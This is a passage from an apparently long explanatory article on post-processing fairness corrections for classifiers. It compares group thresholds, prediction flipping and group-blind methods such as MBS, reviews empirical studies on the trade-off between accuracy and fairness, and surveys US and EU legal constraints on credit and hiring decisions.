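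Fairness and accuracy both improved with this correction because the flip undid a small part of a mistake in the threshold. The lender could have reached 75.8% accuracy with no fairness target, or 72.3% at parity.

Before comparing models, Cruz and Hardt reset each model's group thresholds to whatever gives the highest accuracy with no fairness constraint, a step they call unprocessing. A model that had gained from a correction only because its original threshold was poor loses that advantage. The step doesn't suit a lender that deliberately chose a threshold other than 0.5 because bad loans cost it more than missed good ones. That lender should measure expected cost instead of accuracy.

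### Biased labels

Labels can be wrong in ways that tests on the recorded data cannot detect. Suppose the lender gave late payers in group A time to catch up, but recorded late payers in group B as defaulters. Among 100 applicants in B whose probability of repaying is 0.40 according to the records, perhaps 55 would actually repay.

| 100 such applicants | Right if the lender rejects them | Right if it accepts them | Effect of accepting them |
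|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by recorded labels | 60 | 40 | 20 fewer correct |
| Judged by true outcomes | 45 | 55 | 10 more correct |

Promoting one of these people lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.20 when measured against the recorded labels, but raises it by 0.10 when measured against the true outcomes. The arithmetic is the same as for miscalibrated scores, except that these scores would appear perfectly calibrated on fresh data with the same biased labels.

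In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan objected that researchers cited biased labels as a reason to correct a model, then measured the corrected model's accuracy against the same labels. Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias under controlled conditions. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once the evaluation accounted for the bias.

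Their experiments could do this because the researchers controlled the bias. A lender doesn't, and it can't claim the exception just because its correction scored badly on the recorded labels. It needs outside evidence of how the labels became wrong, such as a change in collection policy or a sample of re-examined cases. Even then, biased labels don't automatically justify full parity. If the true probabilities of all eight rejected applicants in B were 0.15 above the recorded ones, the most accurate decisions would still leave a gap of 20 points, and closing it would lose 0.12 correct predictions even when measured against the true labels.

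### A fixed number of places

When the number of places is fixed, every promotion requires a demotion, and the loss in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the lender can make only four loans, for instance, it reaches parity by replacing the A applicant at 0.85 with the B applicant at 0.80. This swap closes a gap of 20 points and lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for closing the last 20 points when the number of loans could vary.

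*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) challenged the common belief that fairer models in high-stakes public decisions must be less accurate. But whether a loss is negligible depends on the measure. Suppose a city can help 100 of 10,000 residents, and a fairness correction replaces 30 of them. Only 60 predictions change, so accuracy can't move by more than 0.6 points, however bad the replacements are. Precision among the 100 could fall by as much as 30 points. When so few people are selected, a small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the correction did little harm, and precision or a similar measure is a better test.

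### Better data can help both, as in property tax

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of the question, examined US property taxes using 26 million house sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of counties. County assessors estimate what each house is worth, and the owner pays tax in proportion. In 98% of counties the assessments were regressive, meaning owners of cheaper houses paid tax on a larger share of their home's real value.

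Most of the problem comes from having too little data. An assessor who knows little about a house tends to put its value near the local average, which overvalues cheap houses and undervalues expensive ones. Smith and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether more information would help. In both, they trained a separate set of models for each county and tested them on the latest year of sales.

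| | More property features | Neighbourhood data added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Three features of the property, plus the time of sale | The county's own assessment, plus the time of sale |
| Richer model | Up to 12 more property features | Census data on the surrounding area |
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Counties with significant changes in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
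| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| Traded one for the other | 1 | 9 |

Greater accuracy does not guarantee greater fairness. Appeals by homeowners make property assessments more accurate, but they mostly lower valuations. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of houses appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals can therefore make a system more accurate and more regressive at once. Smith and colleagues show that, for two models with the same average error, fairness improves when the mean squared error falls by more than the spread of the predictions does. Richer data usually widens the spread, so accuracy and fairness both improve.

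The study is strong evidence that accuracy and fairness need not conflict when the starting model is weak. It is much weaker evidence about flipping, because the models predicted prices and so there were no labels to flip. Its fairness measure, like equalised odds, was also one that perfect predictions satisfy. A lender aiming for demographic parity couldn't expect the same result, because better data doesn't change the difference in base rates. Smith and colleagues also warn that conflicts may be more common where assessors are already close to the best possible accuracy.

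Collecting new data may close part of an error-rate gap while raising accuracy, so it is worth trying before flipping any predictions.

### Does flipping lose more than retraining?

Post-processing has long had a reputation for being crude, and many researchers have proposed training methods meant to beat it. Cruz and Hardt tested whether it deserves that reputation, using 11,000 models in 11 evaluation tasks. The tasks came from six datasets, five from the US census and one from a survey of medical spending.

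For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. The methods were four standard kinds of model, alone or combined with one of five fairness techniques that act before or during training. They then did the following:

1. Unprocess every model, so that each shows its best accuracy without a fairness constraint.
2. Pick the single most accurate model on validation data, ignoring fairness.
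3. Fit group thresholds to that one model at each tolerance for equalised odds, in steps of one point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data held back until then.

The corrected model matched or beat every other model on every dataset and at every tolerance, within 95% confidence intervals. One popular retraining method took about ten times as long to fit as the standard model it built on.

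On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had gone through a fairness technique. Cruz and Hardt explain that these techniques helped by finding better scores, possibly because they used more computing time. They advise taking the best scores available, whatever method produced them, and fitting group thresholds to them.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which correcting a finished model fails badly. In one, a person's group matches the true label 90% of the time. One other fact, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan, matches it 80% of the time in both groups. A classifier trained only for accuracy ignores the other fact, accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and is right 90% of the time.

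A correction that uses only the classifier's labels now has no information about anyone except their group. To equalise the error rates, it has to give everyone the same chance of acceptance, which makes it right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only the earlier loan would meet equalised odds exactly and be right 80% of the time.

The failure depends on the correction having only the model's labels, not its scores. If the correction could use the scores, they would be 0.97 and 0.69 in the favoured group and 0.31 and 0.03 in the other. The higher score in each group belongs to the people who repaid the earlier loan. Thresholds of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other would pick out exactly those people and recover the 80%. Hardt and colleagues had already proved more generally that if a model's scores are close to the best possible by squared error, correcting them afterwards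 gives close to the best possible result.

Woodworth and colleagues give a second example, in which using scores doesn't help. A model that can use only one fact will use the group and ignore the earlier loan, so its scores will contain no information about the loan either. They propose training under a loose fairness constraint on half of the data, then correcting the result on the other half.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. A correction can use only the information that remains in the model's scores. Cruz and Hardt suspect that modern methods for tables of data, such as gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), lose very little of that information. They did not test images or text, and they looked only at error rates, so their result doesn't establish whether the same is true of a face classifier.

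A more recent criticism is that some researchers draw the trade-off curve by randomly flipping a finished model's labels, and wrongly treat the result as the best the model can do. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) proves that if each group's ROC curve is concave, then for any result of random flipping there is a better one that also adjusts thresholds. The better one lowers the false positive rate by the same amount in both groups, so the gap stays the same and accuracy rises. The twenty applicants show the size of the effect, since equalised odds left 67.0% accuracy with labels alone and 71.4% with scores. The criticism is sound, but it doesn't apply to Cruz and Hardt, who fitted thresholds to scores.

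Chai and colleagues propose a replacement curve. They look for the true and false positive rates in each group that give the highest accuracy within a fairness tolerance, without letting overall accuracy or accuracy within any group exceed what ordinary training achieves. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, this curve was almost flat for equalised odds and fell noticeably for demographic parity. They infer that equalised odds need not lower accuracy.

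That inference goes too far, because the calculation doesn't ensure that any model can reach the rates it produces. For the twenty applicants, the same calculation gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 28% in both groups, with no loss of accuracy. But at a false positive rate of 28%, the highest true positive rate a lender can reach for B with its scores is 69%. The flat curve is only an upper bound on accuracy, and a lender using these scores would still lose 4.4 points.

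Their own correction retrains the last layer of a neural network with a separate adjustment for each group. It matched or beat the other methods they tried, including on CelebA's photographs, which is some evidence that retraining part of a model helps with images.

### Which base models are cheap to correct

A lender may also have to change its tolerance after the model is in use, for instance because a regulator tightens a rule. Retraining for each new tolerance is slow, while moving group thresholds takes seconds. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, asked what kind of model loses least when its owner adjusts it this way. Their analysis starts from parity and loosens the tolerance:

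accuracy at tolerance δ = accuracy at parity + average of |2p − 1| over the people whose decisions change back (counting everyone else as zero)

Allowing a gap of δ instead of requiring parity changes back the decisions for people whose scores lie between the parity thresholds and the thresholds for δ. If many of these scores are close to the parity thresholds, a small loosening restores a lot of accuracy. Among the twenty applicants, the parity thresholds are about 0.655 for A and 0.345 for B. The A applicant with a score of 0.65 is just below the threshold for A. Allowing a gap of 10 points gives that person the loan back and recovers 0.30 of the 0.70 correct predictions lost.

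The formula takes accuracy at parity as given and describes how quickly accuracy recovers away from parity, so a model built to suit it may do no better at exact parity. Pushing scores towards the parity thresholds could also make them worse predictions. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train their model, GFB, both to move scores that lie between 0.5 and the parity threshold towards that threshold and to keep its predictions accurate. They then use ordinary group thresholds to correct the predictions for parity.

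The table compares GFB with the group-threshold method of Zeng and colleagues on an ordinary model, and with EPO and FairBiNN, which need a new model for every tolerance. It gives each method's average hypervolume over five runs. Hypervolume is the area on a chart of accuracy against gap between a method's results and a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap, so larger values are better.

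| Dataset | Thresholds on an ordinary model | EPO | FairBiNN | Thresholds on GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (images) | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace (images) | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.816 |

Preparing the model for correction helped on all four datasets. The gain on CelebA was 0.094, many times the variation between runs of GFB. On Adult it was 0.016, less than the variation between runs, and on COMPAS the runs varied too much to draw much of a conclusion from the gain. Plain thresholds on an ordinary model did worse than at least one retraining method on every dataset except Adult. On a second measure, which penalises a method for poor results at some tolerances, plain thresholds beat both retraining methods on all four datasets.

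These experiments used demographic parity and Cruz and Hardt's used equalised odds, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a lender working with tabular data loses little by correcting a good ordinary model, while for images it may be worth training the model with the later correction in mind.

### Estimating the best possible curve

A disappointing result after a correction can mean that the method was poor or that the loss was unavoidable. Sharma and colleagues describe a way to tell which, using nothing but each person's score and group. It needs no true labels and no details about the people. For demographic parity the steps are:

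1. Split the people into two sets at random.
2. Use the first set to estimate each group's share of the population.
3. Choose a value of λ between zero and the larger group's share, and calculate the two group thresholds.
4. Apply the thresholds to the second set. The gap is the difference between the shares accepted. The expected error is the average of 1 − p over the people accepted and p over the people rejected.
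5. Repeat for other values of λ, and plot the error against the gap.

The authors choose each new λ by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the range that must contain the answer.

For equal opportunity the thresholds are different:

threshold for A = 1 / (2 − λ/π₁A)

threshold for B = 1 / (2 + λ/π₁B)

Here π₁A is the share of the whole population that belongs to A and is truly positive, and π₁B is the same share for B. Both can be calculated from the average scores. With λ = 0.13, the thresholds for the twenty applicants are 0.65 for A and 0.37 for B. The A applicant with a score of 0.65 is therefore at the threshold, and this is the applicant the lender had to demote with some probability to reach equal opportunity.

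The avoidable part of a method's accuracy loss is the difference between its loss and the best curve's loss at the same remaining gap. Greedy swapping brought the forty applicants to parity at a loss of 3.75 points, while the best curve reaches parity at a loss of 2.3, so a better choice of flips could have avoided 1.45 points. The lender could reduce the other 2.3 only by obtaining better scores or accepting a larger gap.

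Sharma and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data with known probabilities, on images where the score was the share of human labellers who chose a category, and on Adult with scores from a logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve had lower error than three established fairness methods throughout. A fourth method, MIFPO, often showed still lower error for demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to MIFPO optimising a looser bound, which classifiers may be unable to reach. Several of the methods also fell short of the best unconstrained accuracy even when the fairness target required no change. A lender can check any fairness tool for this failure before relying on its trade-off curve.

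The estimate assumes the scores are accurate probabilities, so overconfident scores make the curve look too good. Suppose the model in the Columbia simulation had reported 0.93 and 0.07 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2. The method would have estimated an error of 7%, far below the real minimum of 20%, and the true error of any correction would have looked needlessly high by comparison. Similarly, if a model learned its scores from biased labels, the curve will be biased too.

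The guarantees that Sharma and colleagues prove assume exact probabilities and a value of λ fixed in advance. To estimate the error to within 5 points with 95% confidence, their worst-case formula requires about 34,000 people in the second set alone. If the thresholds are fixed beforehand, a standard sampling bound gives about 740. Small groups are the harder problem, because a group's threshold depends on its estimated share, and that estimate can be far off for a rare group even in a large dataset.

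## Flipping predictions when group membership is not recorded or may not be used

Group thresholds work only if the decision-maker knows each applicant's group, and often it doesn't. Regulation B, the US rules on credit discrimination, generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex except on home loans. Even a lender that has this information may break the law by acting on it.

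The alternative is a group-blind rule, which bases each decision on the applicant's other features. To measure any gap between groups, the developers still need some past records that show people's groups, but new applicants never have to state their group.

Such a rule can work because other features carry information about group membership. If they carried none, a classifier that used only those features would accept both groups at the same rate, leaving no gap to close. If groups A and B are equal in size and A's selection rate is 40 points higher, guessing that everyone accepted is in A and everyone rejected is in B is right 70% of the time.

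Accuracy usually falls when group membership cannot be used. Xian and Zhao tested their method with and without it, and the base model that had group membership as an input was always more accurate. That model also generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, though not always when the fairness tolerance was very tight.

### A threshold between two thresholds

For demographic parity, the best group-blind rule is a blend of the two group thresholds. Rearranging the bias-score cut-off gives:

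threshold for one person = P(group A | X) × threshold for A + P(group B | X) × threshold for B

The thresholds that brought the twenty applicants to parity were 0.655 for A and 0.345 for B. With these, someone with a 90% chance of belonging to A would face a threshold of 0.624, and someone with a 50% chance would face the ordinary 0.5. In practice the two group thresholds have to be further apart than this to reach parity, because a flip closes less of the gap on average when the person might belong to the other group.

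### Modification with Bias Scores, step by step

Chen and colleagues turned their theorem about bias scores into a procedure called Modification with Bias Scores (MBS). For demographic parity it runs as follows:

1. Train a model of P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person's true label is positive. This is usually the base classifier itself.
2. Train a second model of P(group A | X), the chance that a person belongs to group A.
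3. Estimate each group's share of the population from the training data.
4. Calculate a bias score for every person in a validation set, a separate set of records with known labels and groups.
5. Sort these people by bias score, highest first. Flip their predictions one at a time, and update the accuracy and the gap after each flip.
6. Among the cut-offs that leave the gap within the tolerance, keep the most accurate.
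7. For each new applicant, calculate the bias score from the two models and flip the prediction if it passes the cut-off.

Step 5 of the paper's pseudocode describes the sort as ascending, but the inequality beside it puts the highest score first, which is the correct order when A is the advantaged group.

The table shows step 4 for five invented applicants, with two groups of equal size. The bias score is the parity effect divided by the flip cost.

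| Score | Chance of being in A | Prediction | Flip cost | Parity effect | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90% | Accept | 0.10 | 1.60 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 20% | Reject | 0.10 | 1.20 | 12 |
| 0.65 | 99% | Accept | 0.30 | 1.96 | 6.5 |
| 0.55 | 60% | Accept | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 10% | Accept | 0.60 | −1.60 | −2.7 |

With a cut-off of 5, the lender flips the predictions for the first three applicants. It rejects the applicant who scored 0.65 and almost certainly belongs to A, but still accepts the fourth, who scored only 0.55 and whose group is uncertain.

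Demoting someone narrows the expected gap only if their chance of being in A is higher than A's share of the population. If A makes up 75% of applicants, an accepted person with a 70% chance of being in A is more likely than average to be in B, so demoting them would widen the gap.

For equalised odds, where the cut-off is a line, Chen and colleagues also offer a faster alternative to testing a line through every pair of validation points. They fix a set of directions in advance and look for the best cut-off along each.

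### Results on faces and incomes

The main test used CelebA's 200,000 photographs. Chen and colleagues trained an image network to predict three labels ("attractive", "big nose" and "bags under eyes") and corrected the predictions for each label for equalised odds, once by sex and once by age. The table gives accuracy, then the equalised odds gap in points, both on test data and averaged over three runs. MBS had a tolerance of 5 points. The 2016 method is by Hardt and colleagues and uses each person's recorded group. The last column shows a 2022 method that retrains the network.

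| Task | Uncorrected | MBS | 2016 method | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 81.9%, 23.8 | 80.1%, 2.2 | 71.7%, 3.8 | 79.1%, 6.5 |
| Attractive, by age | 82.0%, 24.7 | 78.2%, 6.6 | 71.4%, 3.4 | 79.1%, 12.4 |
| Big nose, by sex | 84.1%, 44.9 | 83.3%, 4.3 | 78.2%, 0.5 | 82.9%, 5.0 |
| Big nose, by age | 84.5%, 21.0 | 84.2%, 4.1 | 80.1%, 1.3 | 84.1%, 4.8 |
| Bags under eyes, by sex | 85.2%, 19.0 | 84.7%, 5.6 | 80.2%, 1.7 | 83.4%, 3.0 |
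| Bags under eyes, by age | 85.6%, 13.7 | 85.1%, 5.4 | 81.7%, 1.6 | 83.5%, 1.6 |

On four of the six tasks, MBS lost less than one point of accuracy. The most striking result was for "big nose" by sex, where the gap shrank from 44.9 points to 4.3 and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. This is probably because few women in the data have the label, so a small number of flips changes their true positive rate a lot.

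Tightening the tolerance did not always reduce the gap between groups on test data. For "attractive" by sex, a tolerance of 1 point gave a gap of 0.7 points on the validation data but 4.0 on the test data, and lowered accuracy to 79.3%. A tolerance of 5 points left a test gap of 2.2. The "attractive" label is a human opinion, so accuracy on this task measures agreement with whoever tagged the photographs.

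Chen and colleagues split Adult into 30,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,222 test records, with sex as the group. For demographic parity, MBS was more accurate than an older retraining method at each tolerance, and the test gaps were below or close to the tolerance. All the plotted accuracies lie between about 80% and 83%. On COMPAS, the test gaps exceeded their targets.

### Two other group-blind methods

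Xian and Zhao use the same kind of blended rule but find its weights differently. To the expected loss of each possible prediction, they add a "fairness cost", which is a weighted sum of the person's estimated chances of belonging to each group. The rule picks the prediction with the lowest total. A linear programme sets the weights using only the outputs of the two models, so this step needs neither true labels nor recorded groups.

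This makes the method easy to apply to new data, but more sensitive to errors in the group model. MBS sets its cut-off on people whose groups are recorded, so a poor group model mainly lowers accuracy, and the gap still stays close to the tolerance if the validation set is large. Xian and Zhao set the weights without checking the estimates against recorded groups. They prove that the gap can exceed the tolerance by up to the average error of the group model.

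Calibration removes most of this problem. If a group model gives 1,000 people a 70% chance of being in A, and about 700 are, it will correctly predict the effect of flipping all their predictions even though it can't tell which 700 are in A. Xian and Zhao found that calibrated group models brought the measured gaps closer to the chosen tolerance on real data. However, their calibration method used up training records and replaced detailed predictions with at most a few dozen averages, which lowered accuracy.

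Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid estimating anyone's group. They leave the trained model alone and add a small second model, T, that learns a correction from all of a person's features:

corrected score = original score + T(X)

For a yes-or-no classifier, T adds its correction to the log-odds. An applicant with a score of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20. If T adds 0.30, the log-odds become 0.10 and the score becomes 0.52, so the prediction flips.

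Training T minimises two terms. The first measures how far the corrected scores are from the originals and needs no labels. The second is a fairness penalty, which needs a set of people with recorded groups. Any penalty designed for training fair models can be used, so the method also covers fairness measures for continuous attributes, such as the percentage of a town's residents who belong to a minority.

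Ţifrea and colleagues prove that, for linear and logistic regression, this is equivalent to retraining the model with the same penalty. The base model has the lowest possible average prediction loss, and the first term measures how much the corrected model's loss exceeds it, so the term differs from the ordinary training loss only by a constant. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in their experiments the corrected models came close to retrained ones on several standard datasets, and did much better on some where group membership was recorded for few people.

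The drawback is that a lender has to find the right penalty weight by trial and error, training T and measuring the gap each time, because it can't set a tolerance directly.

### When the group estimate is poor

Suppose the groups are equal in size, scores are spread evenly around 0.5 in both, and the group model is equally accurate for everyone. If it identifies the group correctly 80% of the time, each flip closes on average 60% as much of the gap as a flip with known groups, because the 20% of flips that hit the wrong group widen the gap. The lender needs 1.67 times as many flips and loses 2.78 times as much accuracy, because the total loss grows with the square of the number of flips.

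| Group guess is right | Flips needed, compared with known groups | Accuracy lost, compared with known groups | Demotions that fall on group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 95% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 5% |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 20% |
| 70% | 2.50 | 6.25 | 30% |

Chen and colleagues report that MBS tolerates moderate errors in predicting group membership. When they weakened the model that predicts sex from CelebA photographs, the corrected accuracy and gap barely changed. But sex is easy to predict from a face, and even the weakened model was right about 95% of the time. At that level, the table appears to show a modest extra loss. They also replaced the trained group model with CLIP, an off-the-shelf model that matches images to captions. With a tolerance of 5 points, accuracy on "attractive" by sex fell from 81.6% to 79.9%, and the gap fell from 24.1 points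 to 1.0. So the group model needn't be custom-built, at least when the attribute is easy to predict.

An adapted version of MBS did badly in a much harder test. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied it to records from a public college in Ontario, where a classifier predicts which students will complete their programmes so that advisers can contact the others. This version estimates each student's group from the predicted chance of success alone, whereas Chen and colleagues use all the available features. Two students with the same predicted chance therefore always get the same group estimate and the same decision, so the correction can only change the cut-offs for everyone at once.

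The target was a gap of at most 5 percentage points in true positive rates between women, men and students of unknown gender. The adapted method met it by predicting success for nearly every student. Among students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. Advisers would not have called those students.

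The cause was a very small group, the students of unknown gender. Women and men were already within 3.5 points of each other. The published rates imply that the test data contained 42 students of unknown gender, that 18 of them succeeded, and that the classifier had correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18. To recover the other six, the correction changed 4,842 of 42,138 predictions. This is weak evidence against MBS as published, which would have had 46 features available, but it shows what can happen when the group model is nearly useless and the software still changes predictions to meet the target.

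The same study found no cut-off that brought domestic and international students within 5 points of each other. Under that limit, the software predicted that every student would fail, until McConvey and colleagues relaxed the limit to 10 points. Chen and colleagues had noted that there might be no cut-off that meets the tolerance, though this never happened in their own experiments. Software that finds no such cut-off should stop and report it.

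### Objections to guessing someone's group

Errors in estimating group membership can harm members of the group the correction is meant to help, and those who least resemble the rest of their group fare worst. If the model estimates group from neighbourhood, a member of B who lives in a mostly A area looks like a member of A. The correction may then deny that person a loan they would otherwise have received, and grant one to an A applicant from a mostly B area.

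This makes guessing group membership for a correction different from guessing it for an audit. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses to look for discrimination by lenders. Analysts can allow for errors in such estimates when they calculate an audit's statistics, but in a correction the same errors affect who gets a loan.

Guessing people's group membership also creates sensitive information that they never gave. In a 2022 case from Lithuania (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that data from which someone's sexual orientation can be inferred have the same special protection as a direct statement of it. So a lender in the EU that estimates ethnicity from names can't assume it is exempt from the rules on sensitive data just because it never asked for ethnicity.

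### US employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers hiring and promotion, has prohibited something close to group thresholds since 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores for" them, or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this provision in response to "race-norming", in which a government employment service ranked job seekers only against others of their own race.

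The Supreme Court relied on this provision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city feared a lawsuit over disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without enough justification. The Court held, five to four, that the city had violated Title VII. An employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The majority reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it also may not take the larger step of discarding the whole test for the same purpose.

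An employer therefore can't defend a flip by pointing only to a gap in selection rates. It would have to show that the test was probably unlawful. The Court did not decide whether even that would excuse adjusting individual scores, and the 1991 provision has no exception for it.

Federal pressure to close gaps between groups has weakened. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order can't repeal disparate-impact liability in employment, which is part of the statute (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)), and workers can still sue. But federal agencies are now less likely to challenge an employer for leaving a gap open, and rejected applicants can still challenge one that uses race to close it. Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), courts must also hold plaintiffs from majority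 groups to the same standard of proof as other plaintiffs.

### US credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Section 1002.6(b) of Regulation B, which implements the act, bars lenders from taking race, sex or another protected characteristic into account when they evaluate creditworthiness, with narrow exceptions. A lender that sets a separate threshold for each racial group is taking race into account.

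For decades Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy with unequal results. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July 2026, amends this part of the regulation. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has read the Act as excluding disparate-impact liability, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The agency argues, in KPMG's (2026) summary, that the words "on the basis of" don't refer to an action's effects.

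The rule also narrows the main lawful route for treating groups differently, which is the special purpose credit programmes that the Act lets lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation that opposes the rule, writes that the rule practically eliminates these programmes for lenders that operate for profit.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree with the agency's new reading, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. It ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does, and that law still applies to mortgages.

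### Different treatment or lawful correction?

After the correction for parity, the lender with twenty applicants accepts the B applicant with a score of 0.40 and rejects the A applicant with the same score. On one legal reading this is plain discrimination, because group was the only reason two people with equal prospects got different decisions.

On the other reading, a flip can correct an error in the test. If a recorded score of 0.45 in group B means a 60% chance of repayment, a lower cut-off for B gives the same treatment to people who are equally likely to repay. Case law offers some support for this. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could set different push-up minimums for men and women if the standards were equally demanding. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a county to promote a woman who had scored 73 in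 an interview over a man who had scored 75, under a plan to bring women into jobs that men had dominated. The 1991 amendments also state that they do not affect otherwise lawful affirmative action.

This second reading is a good defence for a lender or employer with evidence that its scores or labels are wrong for one group. It is a weak defence in the case of the twenty applicants, because their scores are calibrated.

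The legal status of group-blind rules is less clear. In *Ricci* the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to all. An employer that fits a correction in advance and then applies the same formula to everyone can argue that it did the same. A federal appeals court accepted a comparable argument in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy even though officials had adopted it partly to promote diversity. The opposing argument is that a model trained to estimate race still uses race when its output changes decisions. The US Justice Department took a similar position in 2025 guidance to recipients of federal money, which warned against neutral criteria that serve as proxies for race. On that view MBS is riskier than an added correction module, because it calculates an explicit group probability for each applicant.

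The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these methods or decided whether a machine-learning score counts as an "employment related test" under the 1991 provision.

### The European Union

Under EU law, whether a lender may hold sensitive data to correct bias is a separate question from whether it may treat applicants differently because of that data.

The AI Act of 2024 deals with the first question. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools, to process special categories of personal data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions were demanding:

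- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

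The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act this year. The European Commission's proposal moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The Commission also proposed relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers kept the stricter test in their May 2026 agreement. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July and that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

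The special categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A lender correcting a gap between men and women therefore doesn't need this permission, although ordinary data protection law still applies. The duty to delete is easier to meet with a group-blind rule, because the developer can erase the sensitive records after fitting it, whereas setting thresholds by ethnicity requires knowing the ethnicity of every future applicant.

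Equality law governs the second question, and the AI Act doesn't displace it. The Court of Justice has allowed some preference for an under-represented group, within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically favoured women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because each man's own circumstances could still outweigh the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. Demoting an A applicant at 0.65 and promoting a B applicant at 0.40 looks most like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, and an automatic threshold does not allow the individual assessment that made the rule in *Marschall* acceptable. But those cases were about sex and public employment, and the Court has not decided whether group thresholds in an automated system are direct discrimination or permissible positive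 action.

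## Who is flipped, and what is owed to them

Suppose the lender with twenty applicants tolerates a gap of 30 points. It can reach that gap by rejecting the A applicant with a score of 0.55 or by accepting the B applicant with a score of 0.45. Either flip lowers expected accuracy by 0.5 points, but the first takes a loan away from one person, while the second gives a loan to another.

There is a choice of whom to flip because group fairness measures are averages. Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* that a correction can therefore change anyone's prediction to meet a group target. Ranking people by how much accuracy is lost when their predictions are flipped narrows the choice, but several sets of flips can still lose nearly the same amount of accuracy.

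### Different methods change different people

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared five methods for improving demographic parity on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing, credit card default records, and Dutch census records. On each dataset, they first trained a neural network for accuracy alone. Two of the methods, the reject option and group thresholds, were post-processing methods. The other three trained a new model, either on altered data or with a fairness goal built into the training. Where possible, they tuned the methods to reach similar accuracy and ratios of selection rates, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

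They then divided the number of people whose predictions every method had changed by the number whose predictions at least one method had changed. This overlap was below 9% on every dataset, and also below 9% for three methods aimed at equalised odds.

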